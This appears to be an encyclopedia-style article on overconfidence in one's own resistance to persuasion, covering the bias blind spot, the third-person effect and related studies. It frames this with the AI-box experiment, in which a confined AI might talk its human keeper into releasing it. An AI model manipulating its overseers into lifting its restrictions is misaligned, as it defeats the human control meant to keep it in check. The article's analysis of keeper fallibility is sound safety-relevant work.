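# Overconfidence in One's Own Resistance to Persuasion and Manipulation

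## What a claim of being unpersuadable asserts

Overconfidence in one's own resistance to persuasion is the belief that advertising, propaganda, fraud and other attempts at influence affect oneself less than they really do. Most people think these attempts work better on others than on themselves. Researchers have studied the belief under several names, including the bias blind spot (the tendency to see bias in other people's judgements more than in one's own), the third-person effect (the tendency to think a message influences others more than oneself) and the illusion of invulnerability (the belief that a common risk, such as falling for a swindle, hardly applies to oneself). Most of that work concerns adverts, political messages and salesmanship. The belief also matters in a dispute about AI, because some proposals for controlling a powerful AI system rely on a keeper, a person who can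 refuse the consent the system needs before its restrictions are lifted.

Some people imagine guarding a confined AI and are sure it could not persuade them to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, wrote down a version of this claim in 2002 as a dialogue between two unnamed people. One proposes sealing an AI in hardware with a single channel to its programmers. The other answers that an AI smarter than any human would talk its way out. The first replies, "No matter what it says, I can always just say no." The exchange ends in a ten-dollar wager, now known as the AI-box experiment.

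Taken literally, the reply is about what the speaker can do, and nobody disputes that a person at a keyboard is able to type "no". The disagreement is over whether they would still want to. "It would make you want to let it out," as the other speaker puts it. To be of use to anyone relying on the keeper, then, the assurance has to be a prediction, and as a prediction it contains at least four claims:

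- I resist better than other people do.
- I would resist with high probability.
- I am sure of that.
- If someone were working on me, I would notice.

People who claim to be unpersuadable may mean that they resist better than others, that they rarely give way, or that they notice attempts to persuade them, and they can be right about one of these and wrong about the rest. Someone who gives way four times in ten resists better than people who give way six times in ten, but is still a poor choice of gatekeeper. The other claims often depend on the claim to notice, because a gatekeeper who spots an attempt can end the conversation or fetch a colleague, while one who misses it has no reason to do either.

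### Persuasion, manipulation and resistance

Persuasion is changing someone's attitude, belief or conduct by communication, usually by giving reasons the person can inspect. A doctor who tells a patient what a drug does, and what is likely to happen without it, is persuading him. He can check her claims and refuse the drug. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving a person or bypassing their judgement. If the doctor lets the patient know that a refusal will upset her, and he takes the drug to stay on good terms, she has manipulated him. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes this second example from a 1986 book on informed consent. Resistance is how far a person's attitude or conduct actually stays the same when someone tries to change it, which may differ from how far they say it would. A patient who says no doctor will ever get him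 to take tablets, but is taking them a few days later, has not resisted.

Usage of "persuasion" varies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, draws the line much as above, between deception and reasons that people can inspect and reject. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" to cover both "rational persuasion" and manipulation, and concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while shaming the client about their body. The assurance "No matter what it says" rules out yielding to good arguments as well as bad ones, so a keeper who means it literally is promising to set their own judgement aside.

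Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and whether a person would notice it depends on the definition. One influential account, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines it as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. If they are right, "I would notice someone manipulating me" is close to a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the objection that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet people commonly count them as manipulation. On this wider view people can notice manipulation, but noticing may not help much, since a parent who recognizes a teenager's nagging may still buy the phone.

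Noticing a tactic sometimes helps. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, list detecting a tactic among the things that can lead people to resist, as when a viewer realises that an advert includes a puppy to soften them up. They also separate the motive to resist from resistance as an outcome, meaning that no change followed an attempt. Briñol, Tormala and colleagues (2004) distinguish four senses of resistance: an outcome, a psychological process such as arguing back, a motivation, and a quality that a person has. People who say they can't be persuaded are claiming the quality, but the evidence they can remember is mostly outcomes, which are ambiguous. An advert may fail because the viewer is strong-minded or because the advert is bad. Since everyday attempts at persuasion often have little effect, nearly everyone can remember resisting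 many times, often against weak attempts.

Claiming to be unpersuadable might itself help people resist persuasion. Fransen and colleagues describe "self-assertion", in which people resist by reminding themselves that nothing can change their minds. But Albarracín and Karan (2022), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, describe a study in which confidence backfired. Trusting their ability to defend their views on abortion and euthanasia made people less inclined to choose articles that agreed with them, and more likely to end up with changed views.

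### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three mistakes that psychologists had long called "overconfidence". Overestimation is believing one's ability, performance or chance of success to be higher than it is, as when a student who got three answers right on a ten-question quiz thinks he got five. Overplacement is wrongly believing one is better than others, as when a student thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty, which means giving too narrow a range for the truth. When people are asked for ranges that they are 90% sure contain values such as the length of the Nile, their ranges miss far more than one time in ten.

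A made-up case shows how the three differ. Suppose each employee of a firm takes ten calls a week from skilled salespeople, and the typical employee turns down five. Ana, Ben and Carla each turn down six on average. Each of them turns down four to eight calls in nine weeks out of ten, and exactly six in only about one week in four. Here is what each believes.

| | Calls they expect to turn down | Range they are 90% sure of | Calls they think a typical colleague turns down | Mistake |
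|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6 to 10 | 7 | Overestimation |
| Ben | 6 | 4 to 8 | 3 | Overplacement |
| Carla | 6 | exactly 6 | 5 | Excessive certainty |

Ana overestimates her own refusals by two, but she overestimates her colleagues' by two as well, so she is right that she leads them by one call. Ben knows his own record of six refusals but puts everyone else's average at three when it is five. Moore and Healy measure overplacement by subtracting a person's real lead from the lead they believe they have, which for Ben gives (6 − 3) − (6 − 5) = 2. Carla has both averages right but wrongly rules out having a bad week.

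People can overestimate their own performance while placing themselves too low relative to others, or do the reverse. Moore and Healy had 82 students take eighteen ten-question trivia quizzes of varying difficulty and paid them for accurate forecasts of their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the hard quizzes, the students averaged 0.71 and thought they had scored 1.50, yet they placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to the other person. On the easy quizzes, they underestimated their own scores by 0.22 and overplaced themselves by 0.48. Across the eighteen quizzes, the more the students overestimated their scores, the less they overplaced themselves (a correlation of −0.64). The students were too certain of their estimates at every level of difficulty. Ranges they held with 90.5% confidence contained the true score 73.1% of the time.

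Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about themselves and worse information about others. After a quiz, a sensible estimate of a score is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (what one expected beforehand) + (1 − w) × (one's impression from taking the quiz)

People give more weight, w, to their old expectation when they guess other people's scores than when they guess their own, because their impression of the quiz is less informative about others. Suppose a student expected everyone, including herself, to score 5, but she found the quiz very hard and everyone scored 1. For illustration, let w be a quarter for her own score and a half for the others'. She then guesses 2 for herself and 3 for them, so she overestimates her score and wrongly concludes that she did worse than the rest. On an unexpectedly easy quiz, she would underestimate her score and wrongly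 conclude that she did better than the rest.

Someone who claims to be unpersuadable is making a forecast before the task, which is when the students' certainty was least justified. Their 90% ranges contained the true score 55.1% of the time before they saw a quiz and 85.6% of the time after they had taken it. Their average forecast of 5.36 was about right across all the quizzes but far too high for a hard one. People who have faced only adverts and sales calls are arguably in a similar position. They may be right that they resist these better than most people do, yet have very little idea how they would do against a much more skilful persuader. The analogy is imperfect, because a student who cannot answer a trivia question usually suspects as much, whereas someone who has just given way to a persuader may feel only that they have learned something.

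### Why a group can be wrong without any one member being wrong

When people are ranked by gullibility, at most half can be less gullible than the median, the person in the middle, but more than half can be less gullible than the mean. *Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) gives the example of ten people taking a test on which one scores 0 and nine score 50. The mean is 45, so nine of the ten beat it. The comparison therefore has to be with the median.

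In a well-known survey by Ola Svenson, 77% of the Swedish participants rated themselves safer drivers than the median. At most 50% can be, so if they all meant the same thing by "safe", at least 27 of every 77 who said so were mistaken. The survey doesn't show which drivers were mistaken, and a survey in which most people called themselves less gullible than the median wouldn't show whether any particular person was wrong. But when at least a third of the people who make a claim are wrong, the claim alone is weaker evidence to someone who knows nothing else about the speaker.

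Benoît and Dubra go further, arguing that such a majority need not contain anyone who has reasoned badly. In effect, they describe 90 drivers, of whom 30 are bad, 30 middling and 30 good, with chances of 4/5, 2/5 and 0 of causing an accident in a given period. Nobody knows their own type at the start. After the first period, 54 drivers have a clean record, of whom 30 are good, 18 middling and 6 bad. Each of the 54 can work out that they have a 5/9 chance of being in the top third and only a 1/9 chance of being in the bottom third. They therefore have good reason to rank themselves above average, and they make up 60% of the population. The published version, *Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011), concludes that better-than-average data alone cannot show overconfidence.

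This objection concerns what one kind of data can prove, and the error may still be real. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015) ran two experiments, using easy quizzes, with tests of overplacement designed to withstand the objection. Participants overplaced themselves more than could be explained if they were rational and interested only in money.

A person who has never been swindled is like a driver with a clean record. They can reasonably think they are harder to fool than most people, though some who reason this way will be wrong, like the six bad drivers. The inference also applies only to the kind of swindler they have met.

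### The likelihood ratio

For whoever has to decide whether to trust a keeper, the assurance is a piece of evidence, and there is a standard measure of how strong a piece of evidence is. It works with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse at odds of 7 to 5 on winning has a 7/12 chance. The likelihood ratio, as *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. In other words, it is how much more often the evidence appears when the claim is true than when it is false. The rule for updating is then:

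posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. Here the claim is that the keeper would hold out, and the evidence is the keeper's saying so. The likelihood ratio is how often people who would hold out give this assurance, divided by how often people who would give in do. Arguing that the assurance is weak evidence means arguing that these two frequencies are close. If they are equal, the ratio is one and the odds don't change.

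## The bias blind spot

People who say they would notice someone manipulating them are claiming to know when something other than good reasons has influenced their judgement. Psychologists have studied this kind of self-knowledge mostly by asking people about biases, which are systematic errors in judgement. One is the halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect, such as their looks, improves one's opinion of them in others. Charming persuaders benefit from it, and listeners who think it only affects other people have little reason to guard against it.

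Most people seem to think they are less biased than others. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reported the first studies of this tendency.

### The 2002 studies

In their first survey, 24 Stanford students read descriptions of eight biases, including the halo effect, taking credit for successes while blaming failures on circumstances, and thinking less of a proposal because the other side in a negotiation made it. The descriptions used the words "effect" and "tendency" instead of "bias". On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly), the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. They rated themselves less susceptible than the average American to all eight biases.

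Stanford students may well reason better than the average American, so Pronin and colleagues asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates instead. They rated themselves 5.05 and the average classmate 5.85. The gap was smaller and was statistically reliable for only four of the eight biases.

The second survey also included three failings that people tend to notice in themselves: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. (People notice the planning fallacy when they mithe deadline, though not when they make the plan.) The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these failings, at 5.68 against 5.05, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If they had only wanted to look good, they could have claimed to procrastinate less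 too. Pronin and colleagues took this as a sign that the blind spot depends on whether people can see the failing in themselves.

Pronin and colleagues surveyed 76 travellers at San Francisco airport about sixteen biases, and six psychology students rated how aware people become of each bias and how badly it reflects on them. The travellers rated themselves about half a point less prone than other travellers to the biases that are hard to notice, and equally prone to the ones that are easy to notice. They also thought they were less prone to the embarrassing biases, but not to the harmless ones. Because the biases that are hard to notice were mostly the embarrassing ones, Pronin and colleagues could not tell which quality explained the travellers' answers. They suspect the two are connected, because people who notice a failing try to cure it and, when they can't, decide that it is common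 and forgivable.

Another study tested whether people would admit to a bias immediately after showing it. Ninety-one Stanford students compared themselves with the average Stanford student on dependability, objectivity, consideration for others, snobbery, deceptiveness and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70–80% of people rate themselves better than average, and judged how the most accurate and objective measures would rate them. Of the 79, only 19 (24%) thought the measures would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves, while 63% thought their own ratings were accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest.

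Some of those who stood by their ratings were presumably right. But if half of the 91 were really better than average, that is at most 46 students, so at least 33 of the 79 were not. Only 19 admitted any bias, so at least 14 denied a bias they had just shown. As with Svenson's drivers, this arithmetic assumes that everyone meant the same thing by the words, and "considerate" is at least as open to interpretation as "safe".

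The last study compared the biases of paired strangers. Twenty pairs matched 18 photographs with 18 self-descriptions in what the experimenter called a test of social intelligence. They then received false scores. One randomly chosen member of each pair was told they had 14 right and stood at the 80th percentile, and the other that they had 6 right and stood at the 30th. Each then rated the test's validity from 1 to 7. In 15 of the pairs, the "successful" partner rated the test as more valid than the "failing" partner did, and the average ratings in those pairs were 4.53 and 2.13.

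The experimenter then explained that some people find tests more valid when they do well on them. Both partners saw both scores and both ratings, and were asked how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. Across the 15 pairs, people rated the influence on their partner at 4.30 and on themselves at 3.57. Most of that difference came from people who thought they had done well, who gave 5.00 for their partner and 3.67 for themselves. Their ratings were partly justified, since their partners' opinions of the test really were further from the middle of the scale. The people who thought they had done badly were less justified. They had criticized the test far more strongly than their partners had praised it, yet they rated the influence on themselves at 3.40 and on their partners at 3.60.

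One could argue in their defence that people with good grounds for thinking themselves perceptive about others can fairly doubt a test that gives them a low score. But the same defence applies equally to the partner, and few of the "successful" partners seem to have extended it.

### Replications

The 2002 samples were small, so Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues repeated the classmates survey and the study of personality traits with larger ones in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (2021). They publicly registered their plans beforehand and recruited Hong Kong undergraduates and American online workers. All the ratings below are on the 1-to-9 scale, and the "noticeable failings" are procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy.

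| Participants | Compared with | Biases: self / others | Noticeable failings: self / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Stanford students (Pronin and colleagues) | Average American | 5.31 / 6.75 | – |
| 30 Stanford students (Pronin and colleagues) | Average classmate | 5.05 / 5.85 | 5.68 / 5.05 |
| 45 Hong Kong students (Chandrashekar and colleagues) | Average student there | 5.60 / 6.35 | 6.20 / 6.49 |
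| 303 American online workers (Chandrashekar and colleagues) | Other people | 4.64 / 5.78 | 5.35 / 5.87 |
| 621 American online workers (Chandrashekar and colleagues) | Average American | 4.69 / 6.48 | 5.52 / 6.25 |

The gap for biases appeared every time, but the other half of the 2002 result did not replicate. Both American samples also rated themselves better than others on the noticeable failings. Pooling their samples, Chandrashekar and colleagues estimated that this gap was about a third as large as the gap for biases, in standard deviations, and they think the original survey was too small to detect it. So some of the blind spot is probably ordinary self-flattery, which also affects how people rate themselves on failings like procrastination, and the rest needs another explanation. FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists this as the only replication of the 2002 paper, *The Bias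 Blind Spot*, and records the outcome as mixed.

Most participants again refused to admit bias. After reading about the better-than-average effect, 9 of 43 Hong Kong students (21%) and 109 of 621 Americans (18%) conceded that their trait ratings had been too favourable. These percentages include all participants, whereas the 24% at Stanford included only students who had rated themselves above average, so the lower figures don't show that denial has grown. The Hong Kong students were taking a social psychology class and already knew about biases in judgement, but this doesn't seem to have made them more willing to admit to one.

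Chandrashekar and colleagues also found that people who believe more strongly in their own free will have a somewhat larger blind spot, with correlations of about 0.17 to 0.22. A keeper who says "I can always just say no" expresses a similar belief. The correlations are weak, however, and don't show causation.

### Looking inward and finding nothing

Pronin (2007) names two main sources of the blind spot besides the wish to think well of oneself. One is the introspection illusion, in which people trust introspection to reveal what influenced their judgement even when the influence was unconscious.

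Suppose Maya, who sits on a hiring panel, prefers a candidate from her old university, and someone asks whether the connection swayed her. She thinks back over the interview and remembers the candidate's clear answers but no thought about the university, so she concludes that she was fair. But if the connection had made the answers sound clearer, she would remember the same thing. Her colleague Tom then prefers a candidate from his old university. Maya can't observe Tom's thoughts, but she knows that people tend to favour their own, so she suspects him. When Tom protests that he thought only about the answers, she gives this little weight, although she cleared herself on the same kind of evidence.

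The idea that people cannot detect influences on their judgements by introspection goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. If that is right, people can often say what they concluded and what they were thinking about at the time, but must guess what led them to the conclusion, much as an observer would.

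Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005), in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, tested whether people judge their own bias and other people's by different standards, as Maya does. In one experiment, Cornell students predicted how likely they were, compared with other students, to experience events such as getting lung cancer, owning a home and living past 80. Other students each saw one person's predictions and judged how much wishful thinking had shaped them. They were more suspicious the further the predictions strayed from what people would normally say (a correlation of 0.45). Students judging their own predictions ignored this warning sign (a correlation of −0.01).

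In a second experiment, Ehrlinger and colleagues asked 127 students how they had decided whether a set of personality ratings was biased. Students who had judged themselves rated their effort to get inside their own head at 5.38 on a nine-point scale, while those who had judged another student rated their effort to get inside that student's head at 4.39. Those who had judged another student reported relying more on general ideas about how people behave (5.74 versus 4.60).

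Both experiments also showed that people admit to bias more readily in general than in a specific judgment. Students thought the predictions or ratings they might make were more open to bias than the ones they had made a few minutes earlier. A person can therefore agree that people like them are easily persuaded and still feel sure they are not being swayed in their current conversation, because only there can they examine their own thinking.

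Direct tests of the mechanism have given mixed results. In *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior* (2007), Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler reported that people relied more on looking inward when they judged their own bias, and more on how people generally behave when they judged someone else's. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022), Mandel, Collins and colleagues asked 404 Americans and Canadians the same questions. These participants said they relied more on general behaviour in both cases, though by a smaller margin when judging themselves. How much they favoured looking inward when judging themselves accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the size of the blind spot.

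That is thin support, but the test relies on people's reports of how they reached a judgement, and if Nisbett and Wilson are right, such reports are often unreliable. The Cornell students' different treatment of unusual predictions is better evidence for the double standard, because it doesn't depend on anyone describing their own thinking.

### Taking one's own view for plain reality

The other source is naive realism, which is taking one's own view of things to be simply how they are. It leads people to see bias in others in a few steps:

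1. I see this matter as it is.
2. Other reasonable people who look at it will see the same.
3. This person has looked at it and disagrees.
4. So something must be distorting this person's view, such as self-interest or loyalty to a party.

People never apply this reasoning to themselves, because nobody disagrees with their own current opinion. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) also start from the fact that other people's judgements sometimes differ from one's own. In *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, Oeberst and Imhoff include the blind spot in a broader theory that several biases arise because people process information in ways that fit their existing beliefs.

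In a Gallup poll that Ehrlinger and colleagues quote, taken after the disputed 2000 US presidential election, 94% of George W. Bush's supporters thought the Supreme Court's ruling on the Florida recount was fair, compared with 17% of Al Gore's. Two thirds of Gore's supporters thought the justices' personal politics had influenced their decision, but under a third of Bush's did.

Only varsity athletes (members of the university's official teams) could use a new weight room at Cornell. Ehrlinger and colleagues asked varsity athletes and athletes in the informal campus leagues to imagine a student committee deciding whether to open it to everyone. The athletes rated whether being a varsity or informal athlete would help a committee member see the issue clearly (scores above zero) or get in the way (scores below zero). Varsity athletes gave a fellow varsity athlete +2.41 and an informal athlete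 −4.22. Informal athletes gave one of their own +0.90 and a varsity athlete −2.14. Each group treated its own stake as a source of insight and the other group's as a source of bias. Students attending campus events about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict showed the same pattern with their ethnic and religious ties, although the Jewish students thought their own ties brought neither much insight nor much bias.

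The blind spot also depends on who the other person is. In *Everyone I Don't Like Is Biased* (Walker and colleagues, 2026), participants rated themselves considerably less biased than the average respondent and than someone they knew and disliked, but no less biased than someone they knew and liked. Democrats and Republicans rated themselves somewhat less biased than other members of their own party and much less biased than members of the other party. Similarly, students in the first survey, in 2002, rated one of their parents about as biased as themselves. Naive realism would produce this pattern if people mostly like those who agree with them. A general tendency to think badly of people one dislikes would also produce it, and Walker and colleagues' analysis gives this explanation more support because liking accounted for the differences.

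Cruz and Mata (2025), in *Motivated bias blind spot*, report that people admit to more or less bias depending on how desirable the bias is. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people often know when moral motives have shaped their beliefs, and approve. For example, someone who believes a friend's denial partly out of loyalty may well know this and consider loyalty a good reason. Similarly, a keeper might notice that an AI system was persuading them by appealing to their conscience, and not object.

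### How much the wording of the questions explains

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the blind spot is largely a product of how researchers ask about it. Researchers typically begin a question by telling participants that people show a certain tendency. Participants then repeat this claim when asked about the average person, but answer more freely about themselves because they have been told nothing about themselves in particular.

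The results of two experiments, with 653 and 404 participants, matched this prediction. In the first, 74.4% of participants rated the average respondent above the middle of the scale, but only 49.6% rated themselves above it. In the second, the figures were 77.7% and 61.9%. Self-ratings also varied more from person to person than ratings of others. Mandel and colleagues conclude that if the explanation is mainly right, the blind spot will have little effect outside the laboratory.

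A result from the 2002 surveys fits their account. For the second survey, Pronin and colleagues changed "people" to "some people" in the descriptions to avoid pressing students to call their peers biased. The gap fell from 1.44 points to 0.80, but the wording may not be the reason, because they also switched the comparison from Americans to classmates.

Still, the explanation seems incomplete. Hearing that most people do something is evidence that you do it too, unless you have some reason to think you are different, so the wording does not force people to apply the information to everyone but themselves. An ordinary blind spot would also fit the predictions, since that means rating others as more biased than oneself, and self-ratings could easily vary more because people know more about themselves. The explanation also does not cover the disliked acquaintances in Walker and colleagues' work,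 whom participants had not heard described as biased, or the partners in the sham test of social intelligence. The wording probably makes the gap look bigger than it is, but people still see themselves as exceptions without it.

### Whether intelligence protects

*Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) covers classic reasoning biases such as anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it. In two studies, the blind spots of people with higher cognitive ability were no smaller than other people's, and if anything were larger.

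Readers have sometimes taken this to mean that clever people are more biased, which is a different claim. A LessWrong post, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, criticizes Jonah Lehrer's magazine piece "Why Smart People Are Stupid" for this mistake, noting that West and colleagues say twice that most cognitive biases are weaker in people of higher ability. In Mandel and colleagues' second experiment, participants who scored higher on a reasoning test were less prone to three of the six biases, including anchoring, but also had slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.20).

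In Mandel and colleagues' first experiment, the correlation arose because people with higher scores rated themselves as less biased, and in the second because they rated others as more biased. Other researchers, using a different set of biases and people's own reports of their school test scores, found either no link or a small one in the opposite direction. Intelligence probably has little effect on the blind spot either way, even though it helps people avoid some of the biases themselves.

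Professional experience may not help either. Mandel and colleagues cite surveys in which forensic experts saw bias as a problem for other forensic experts but much less in their own judgements. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) argues that experience can even increase bias, because experts bring stronger expectations to what they see.

### Whether the people who claim less bias are right

Some people really are less biased than others, so a person who rates themselves as less biased than average may be correct. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) built a questionnaire in which people rate themselves and the average American on 14 biases, from 1 to 7. The average difference between the two ratings is the size of a person's blind spot. Their paper, *Bias Blind Spot*, points out that a large score could belong to a poor decision-maker who doesn't know it or a good one who does, or that the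 score could be unrelated to how well a person makes decisions.

People's claims to be no more biased than average cannot all be right. According to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Almost Everyone Believes They Are Less Biased Than Their Peers* (2015), only one of Scopelliti and colleagues' 661 participants said they were more biased than the average person. If the 661 were typical of the people they compared themselves with, and took "average" to mean the median, then about 330 of them were more biased than average, and at least 329 of those did not say so. The likelihood ratio for the statement "I am no more biased than average" is then at most 1 ÷ (329/330), or about 1.003, so hearing it from someone is almost no evidence that it is true.

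Even if nearly everyone claims to be less biased than others, the size of the claimed advantage could still indicate how biased a person is. Benoît and Dubra's drivers with clean records had good reason to rank themselves above average. If people have similarly good evidence about their own bias, those who claim the biggest advantage should, on the whole, be the least biased.

Researchers have mostly not found that people with a larger bias blind spot, who see themselves as less biased than others, are actually less biased. Scopelliti and colleagues report that the size of a person's blind spot is unrelated to their general decision-making ability. West and colleagues found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the classic biases. Mandel and colleagues tested participants for six biases and compared the results with their blind spots for the same six. A larger blind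 spot went with less actual bias only for the halo effect, and with six tests there is roughly a one-in-four probability of getting at least one such result by chance.

These tests could have missed a modest link between claimed and real freedom from bias. Each of Mandel and colleagues' participants saw only one version of each task, so the measure of any one person's bias was rough. The findings do count against a link strong enough to let someone identify unbiased people by asking them. They also concern biases in general, and people might know more about how they respond to persuasion, which usually comes from someone else and is sometimes easy to see. Research on the third-person effect addresses that more directly.

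### Who takes advice

Even if a large blind spot doesn't go with worse decisions overall, Scopelliti and colleagues found that it predicts how people compare their own judgement with other people's. Participants with larger blind spots were more inclined to think themselves better than average at easy tasks and worse than average at hard ones, the same pattern that Moore and Healy found with quizzes. Vanity alone wouldn't lead them to rate themselves below average at hard tasks. They seem to judge from how a task feels to them and forget that it feels much the same to everyone else.

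According to a summary of the research by Carnegie Mellon University, where several of the researchers worked, people with a large blind spot were also the most likely to ignore advice from peers or experts and the least likely to learn from training meant to reduce bias. Ignoring advice makes sense if they think the adviser is the biased one. This matters for a keeper, because a colleague who says "I think it's getting to you" can only help someone who is prepared to believe it.

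## The third-person effect

Persuasion is only one source of error in judgement, and surveys of the bias blind spot seldom included direct questions about it. Researchers who study the third-person effect ask people about persuasion directly.

The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the effect in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983). He proposed that people in the audience for a persuasive message expect it to affect others more than themselves, and that this expectation may lead them, or people outside the audience, to act. For example, a father might think an advert for a scarce toy is silly, but buy the toy before it sells out because he expects other parents to fall for the advert.

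Davison supported the idea with several small experiments and old opinion polls. In 1945 the Opinion Research Corporation asked Americans whether the mass killing of Jews in Europe had changed their attitude to Jews in the United States. In each of two surveys, nearly four out of five said it had not. In one of them, more than half expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse.

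These answers don't strictly conflict, since someone who expects some other people to change is right even if only a fifth of them do. No one measured the respondents' attitudes before they heard the news, so those who reported no change may have been wrong. Davison recognized the difficulty and asked whether people overestimate the effect on others or underestimate the effect on themselves.

### How large the gap is

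In *Discrepancy between Perceived First-Person and Perceived Third-Person Mass Media Effects*, Tiedge, Silverblatt and colleagues (1991) surveyed two cities in the American Midwest and found that almost 90% of respondents thought the mass media influenced other people more than themselves. Better-educated respondents thought the media influenced others even more, but did not give correspondingly higher estimates for themselves.

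An early meta-analysis, which is a study that pools the results of many others, combined 121 estimates from 32 studies of the gap between people's ratings of influence on others and on themselves. The average was r = .50, where r is the correlation between whom a rating is about (oneself or others) and how much influence the rater reports. By psychology's usual conventions that is a large effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, one randomly chosen participant's rating of the influence on others would be higher than another's rating of the influence on themselves about four times in five, compared with half the time if there were no gap. The average does not mean that half of people show the effect. It also leaves open whether anyone is mistaken, because people who really do resist better than others would also give themselves lower ratings.

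The gap was larger in non-random samples and among college students, possibly because students think they are smarter than other people. Four in five may therefore be too high for the general public. Sun, Pan and Shen (2008), in *Understanding the third-person perception*, later pooled 372 effect sizes from 106 studies and found that the gap was robust and did not depend on how the studies were run.

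### What widens and narrows it

The gap depends heavily on whether it would be embarrassing to be influenced. Sun and colleagues report results for different kinds of message as d, the gap in standard deviations (an r of .50 corresponds to a d of about 1.15). The gap was 0.86 for messages that people think it bad to be influenced by and 0.65 for ambiguous messages. For messages that it is good to heed, such as appeals to drive sober, it was −0.17, meaning that people rated the influence on themselves slightly higher, but the uncertainty range included zero.

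If the gap comes from wanting to think well of oneself, it should reverse for good causes, because being persuaded by them is flattering. Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses*, argue that earlier analysts missed this reversal because they pooled very different kinds of message. For example, listeners may agree with rap lyrics that condemn violence but report little impact because they dislike rap. Moser and colleagues therefore reanalysed only the advertising studies in Sun and colleagues' data, since adverts are mainly meant to persuade. The effect size d was 0.83 for undesirable adverts and −0.47 for desirable ones, though the second figure is based on only seven effect sizes.

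Moser and colleagues then reanalysed a 2017 meta-analysis of public service announcements, which had found a d of only −0.09. After they reread the studies and dropped some as unsuitable, the figure was −0.16 across 33 effect sizes. In the random draw described above, the rating for oneself would then be higher about 55 times in 100. This small reversal depends on their choices about which studies to exclude. The wide gap for undesirable messages is much more secure, and it is the relevant one for a keeper, who gives an assurance about an influence that it would be bad to yield to.

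People also think strangers are easier to sway than their friends. Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, asked 300 people in Britain and 302 in the United States to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that various people can identify false or misleading news. The British participants gave themselves 5.14 on average, their friends and family 4.18, and people in general 3.47. The American figures were nearly identical. Meirick (2005), in *Rethinking the Target Corollary*, found that people thought cigarette adverts affected the public more than their friends. But how distant respondents felt from a group generally did not predict how much they thought the adverts influenced it.

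Something other than distance may therefore affect the gap. Sun and colleagues found that it also depended on whether the others seemed vulnerable, whether they resembled the person answering, and whether they were a likely audience for the message. In *Behind the third-person effect*, McLeod, Detenber and Eveland suggest why the audience matters. People assume that more exposure means more influence on others, but they think the influence on themselves depends on circumstances. A woman who watches a lot of crime drama might expect it to make her neighbours fearful because they watch so much of it, but not expect it to affect her because she knows how the writers work.

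Chen and Chiu (2026), in *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, studied the gap for health misinformation written by AI. They showed people health messages written by either an AI or a human, and later gave them one of three kinds of training. The gap was wider among participants who knew more about AI, thought more critically, or were more confident that they could check health information. It was also wider among those who felt fear, anxiety or confusion, and narrower among those who felt hope or found the messages mentally taxing. The result for mentally taxing messages resembles Moore and Healy's finding that people stopped placing themselves above others on quizzes when the questions were hard.

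The wider gap among knowledgeable people may be partly justified, since knowing that chatbots invent references helps people catch the fake ones. But training that made people more accurate at spotting misinformation also narrowed the gap. The training that narrowed it most exposed people to weakened emotional manipulation so that they would recognise it later. If the gap simply reflected skill, we might expect training to widen it. Perhaps people instead learned how hard misinformation is to spot.

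### Acting on the belief

Davison's claim about behaviour has weaker support than his claim about perception. Researchers have mostly tested it by asking whether people who see a wider gap between a message's effect on others and its effect on themselves are more willing to censor it. Perloff and Shen (2023) review the evidence in *The Third-Person Effect 40 Years After Davison Penned It*. Benjamin Lyons and Ye Sun, two of the scholars who replied in *Another Point of View*, point out that the correlations between the gap and people's behaviour are only about .11 to .15, which means the gap accounts for one or two per cent of the variation in what people do.

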